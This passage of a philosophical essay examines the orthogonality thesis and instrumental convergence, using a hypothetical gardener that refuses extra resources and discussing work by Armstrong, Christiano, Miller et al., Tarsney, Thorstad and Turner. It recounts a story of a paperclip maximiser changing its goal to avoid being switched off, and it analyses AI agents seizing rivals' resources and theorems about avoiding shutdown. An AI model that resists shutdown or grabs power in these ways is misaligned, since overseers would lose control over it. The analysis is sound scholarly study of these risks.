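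Whether Armstrong's exclusion applies depends on how broad the ban is.

| What the agent wants never to do | What it may learn | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold more than 10 units | Anything it can learn using 10 units | No |
| Gain influence over other agents | Gardening, but perhaps not persuasion | Perhaps in part |
| Become more able to affect anything | Almost nothing | Yes |

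An agent with the broadest ban on gaining power could break the ban just by observing its surroundings, since noticing a dry plot would make it better at watering. It might be highly intelligent at the start, but it couldn't respond to anything new. Armstrong's thesis doesn't cover this agent, so these limitations are not a counterexample.

The narrowest ban causes a less obvious problem if thinking takes resources. Suppose a computer can count as a unit. A mind that runs on 1,000 units could want never to hold more than 10, but it would break that limit just by running. Succeeding at this goal therefore limits how intelligent the mind can be. Armstrong's exclusion, as he words it, doesn't apply, because the goal doesn't refer to intelligence. The strong thesis still passes Arbital's test, because a hired gardener would also have to think with at most 10 units.

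Arbital also makes an exception for goals that specify how an agent thinks and not just what happens, such as making paperclips for some reason other than valuing paperclips. This exception would cover a goal of never *planning* to gain power, but not a goal of never holding an eleventh unit, which concerns only what happens.

Exceptions like these can make the thesis look empty. One commenter on the Arbital page objects that the thesis is a tautology if it covers only the goals that powerful agents can have. Armstrong avoids this problem because his exclusions are narrow and he specifies them in advance. Someone who answered the handicap objection by excluding goals that forbid gaining power would still face it.

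### A race between unequal projects

Critics can accept all this and reply that few agents can pursue such goals forever without facing competitors. They can cite Christiano, who worries in the comments on Arbital's page that systems seeking only influence may have an advantage over systems that must keep their internal processes in line with some other goal.

To estimate how much a small disadvantage would matter, he imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. Luck makes the productivity of each project vary, typically by a factor of two in either direction. More exactly, the logarithm of productivity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ln 2. If the typical productivity of one project is a fraction r of the other's, its chance of winning is

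P = Φ(ln r / (√2 × ln 2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The factor √2 is there because luck affects both projects. A 5% handicap means that r = 0.95, so P is about 48%.

| Handicap | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 5% | 48% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 99% | About one in a million |

Christiano noted that a handicap matters more if luck averages out over time or if there are more competitors. For example, if progress compounded over 100 rounds with independent luck in each, a 5% handicap would reduce the chance of winning to about 30%.

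His view that the disadvantage would not be catastrophic is reasonable for a system that is slightly less efficient than its rivals but willing to gather as many resources as they do. It does not apply to an agent that refuses resources. The limited gardener gets as much from each unit as the unlimited gardener, but it has only a hundredth of the units, so in a competition to tend the most plots it would tend 99% fewer.

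This handicap doesn't refute the strong thesis, which concerns how well an agent uses the resources it has. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed treating orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could think about 95% as efficiently as any other agent with equivalent resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which the efficiency gap must shrink towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. The limited gardener could pass either test and still lose to its competitors.

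### What losing shows

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that competition could change agents' goals. An agent that is by far the most powerful in its environment can keep whatever goal it has. If it has to worry about a few powerful neighbours, it will probably modify its goal somewhat. If it has many equally capable rivals and can't survive doing even slightly worse than they do, it will give up nearly all of its original goal for one suited to survival.

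Agents change their goals because other agents can partly observe those goals, and treat an agent differently depending on what they see. In one story, a paperclip maximiser thinks its programmers may switch it off. The programmers wouldn't believe a promise to look after them, so the maximiser changes its goal to include their wishes. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Under extreme competition, every agent keeps giving up a little more of its original goal for a slight advantage, until the survivors all have nearly the same goal.

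Miller and colleagues call orthogonality strong if almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, and weak if each combination is possible in some environment. Their argument counts against their strong form. Arbital's strong form is about whether an agent must be defective to have a certain goal, so a hostile environment is not enough to refute it.

Their reasoning also suggests that refusing power could help an agent survive. Neighbours who can see that the limited gardener will never hold more than 10 units need not fear that it will take theirs, and they may be willing to trade with it or protect it. They have good reason to join forces against the unlimited gardener.

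*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, predicts that competition will favour goals that lead agents to increase their intelligence and keep their options open. It argues, in part, that an agent devoted to paperclips has to keep translating its idea of a paperclip into new scientific terms as it learns, and that rivals without this burden may outcompete it. The post accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and lists evidence that would count against its prediction, such as agents that pursue intelligence routinely losing to agents with narrow, rigid goals. One commenter points out that ants are very successful because they are well suited to their surroundings, and suggests that large numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete very clever ones.

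Even if the prediction is right, it is about which agents will be common, not which ones reason well. Suppose the unlimited gardener seizes the limited gardener's 10 units and puts it out of action. The limited gardener has failed by the standard of survival. It has also lost something by its own standard, because it wanted 20 tended plots and now has none. Whether it reasoned badly depends on what it could have done. If it could have protected itself with one of its 10 units but didn't, it neglected a means to its end, and an instrumentalist can criticise it for that.

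If only a fence bought with an eleventh unit could have saved the gardener, whether it should have bought one depends on how much it minds breaking its limit. Suppose it values each plot tended for a season at 1 and breaking the limit at a single loss of 100. With the fence it would tend 20 plots every season, and without the fence none. The fence is then worth buying if it protects the gardener for more than five seasons, because 5 × 20 = 100. A gardener with these preferences that could foresee ten more seasons would make a mistake by keeping its limit. But if it cares more about the limit than about any number of plots, it would be right to keep the limit and lose them all.

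Survival is also a poor measure of how well an agent pursues any other goal. A gardener that locked itself in a vault might outlast all the others without ever tending a plot.

### Ranking options by influence

A critic might measure influence instead of counting units. Influence is harder to measure because it also depends on what an agent can do with the units, and Tarsney shows that we can't always rank options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

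One position clearly gives an agent more power than another if the agent could do everything in it that it could do in the other, and more. Tarsney proves that, given such a choice, an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. But most real choices involve trade-offs, in which each option rules out something the other allows.

He also proves that no ranking of all possible positions reliably predicts which ones such agents prefer. To see why, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent with a veto can rule out one of them, which leaves the other nine equally likely. An agent with a boost can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/12. The table gives the expected utility of each power for two kinds of agent.

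| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 1/4, or 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants the veto so that it can avoid the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants the boost. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't say which power it would find more useful.

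The eleventh unit poses a similar problem. Once the gardener has held 11 units, it can never reach the outcome it wants most, in which it tends its 20 plots without ever exceeding the limit. Leaving the eleventh unit idle wouldn't change this, because the gardener would still have held it. So if we describe outcomes in enough detail to include what this gardener cares about, holding 11 units doesn't necessarily give it more power than holding 10, because each position allows some outcome that the other rules out.

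Tarsney thinks that absolute or nearly absolute power is different. Most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted by the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. The exceptions are agents that already have very good prospects without seeking power, and agents that would lose a lot of utility by seeking it. The limited gardener is both, since it can already tend its 20 plots and would have to break its limit to get more power.

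He also considers agents that are averse to seeking power as such. If we know nothing about an agent, he suggests, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so it may still be more likely to seek power than to avoid it. This reasoning is sensible for predicting what an unknown agent will do, but it isn't a reason to criticise an agent that we know to be averse to power.

### Theorems about most goals

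Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals lead agents to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would help an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Refusing would leave him with less money, but nobody would call it a defect in his reasoning.

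*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that resembles the gardeners' situation. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise the total value of their states. The agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever it can use them to gain more elsewhere. It will also take them from a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

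Suppose a designer makes the unlimited gardener care about its neighbours' land, so that ruining it would be as bad as losing 500 plots. The gardener would still seize the 990 units, because doing so would gain it 1,980 plots. If ruining the land were as bad as losing 2,000 plots, it would leave them alone. Thorstad points out that the model gives no reason to expect the lower figure, and that designers might choose a high one. The model also cannot represent the limited gardener, because the agent's utility depends only on the state of each region, not on how many resources the agent holds.

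A later theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues is about keeping options open. In a simplified version, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign four different values to the outcomes at random, there is a 75% chance that the best outcome requires staying on. In this sense, staying on is the better choice for most goals.

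Thorstad objects that we can learn little from this about any particular agent. An agent that values being switched off most will switch itself off, even though most ways of swapping its values between outcomes would make it stay on. In his words, the agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof", where an involution is a swap of this kind. Similarly, the limited gardener acts on the values it has, even though many ways of rearranging them would make it take the eleventh unit.

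He also shows that the result depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose we replace the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same, but then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will choose, which also undermines the original argument that they will avoid being switched off.

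Thorstad doesn't show that the AI systems people build will refrain from seeking power. Designers could train a system to maximise its number of plots, and it would have good instrumental reasons to take its neighbours' units. If most goals training might produce favour gaining power, designers who want a gardener that stops at 10 units will have to give it that limit deliberately and check that it has learned the limit.
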